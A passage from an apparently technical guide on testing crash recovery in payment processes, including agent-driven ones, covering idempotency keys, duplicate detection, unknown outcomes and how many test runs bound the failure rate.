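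- Deliver the bank's first reply after the process has repeated the request.
- Restart after the key has expired. The process should look up the payment or ask a person, not send a new request.
- If the process is an agent, restore a checkpoint from before the payment. The record of the payment and its key should survive.
- Submit two genuine $100 invoices from the same supplier. The bank should pay both.

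The last case catches systems that treat similar requests as duplicates. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that matching calls by their contents would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. In 30 cases, it would also have matched changes that the task required, and might have blocked them.

If the bank accepts no keys and offers no reliable lookup, recovery should mark the outcome at the four "pending" points as unknown and refer it to a person. *Matoi* (2026) includes a similar test, in which the process crashed after saving its intention but before sending the request. Recovery kept the outcome as unknown and canceled the later steps, although the receiver's ledger showed no effect.

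Each crash point needs many runs, especially if a language model takes part in the recovery. If 20 independent runs all succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a failure at each point, or 2,100 for the seven points in the table. The tester should repeat the runs after any change to the model, the retry rules, the storage or the bank's interface.
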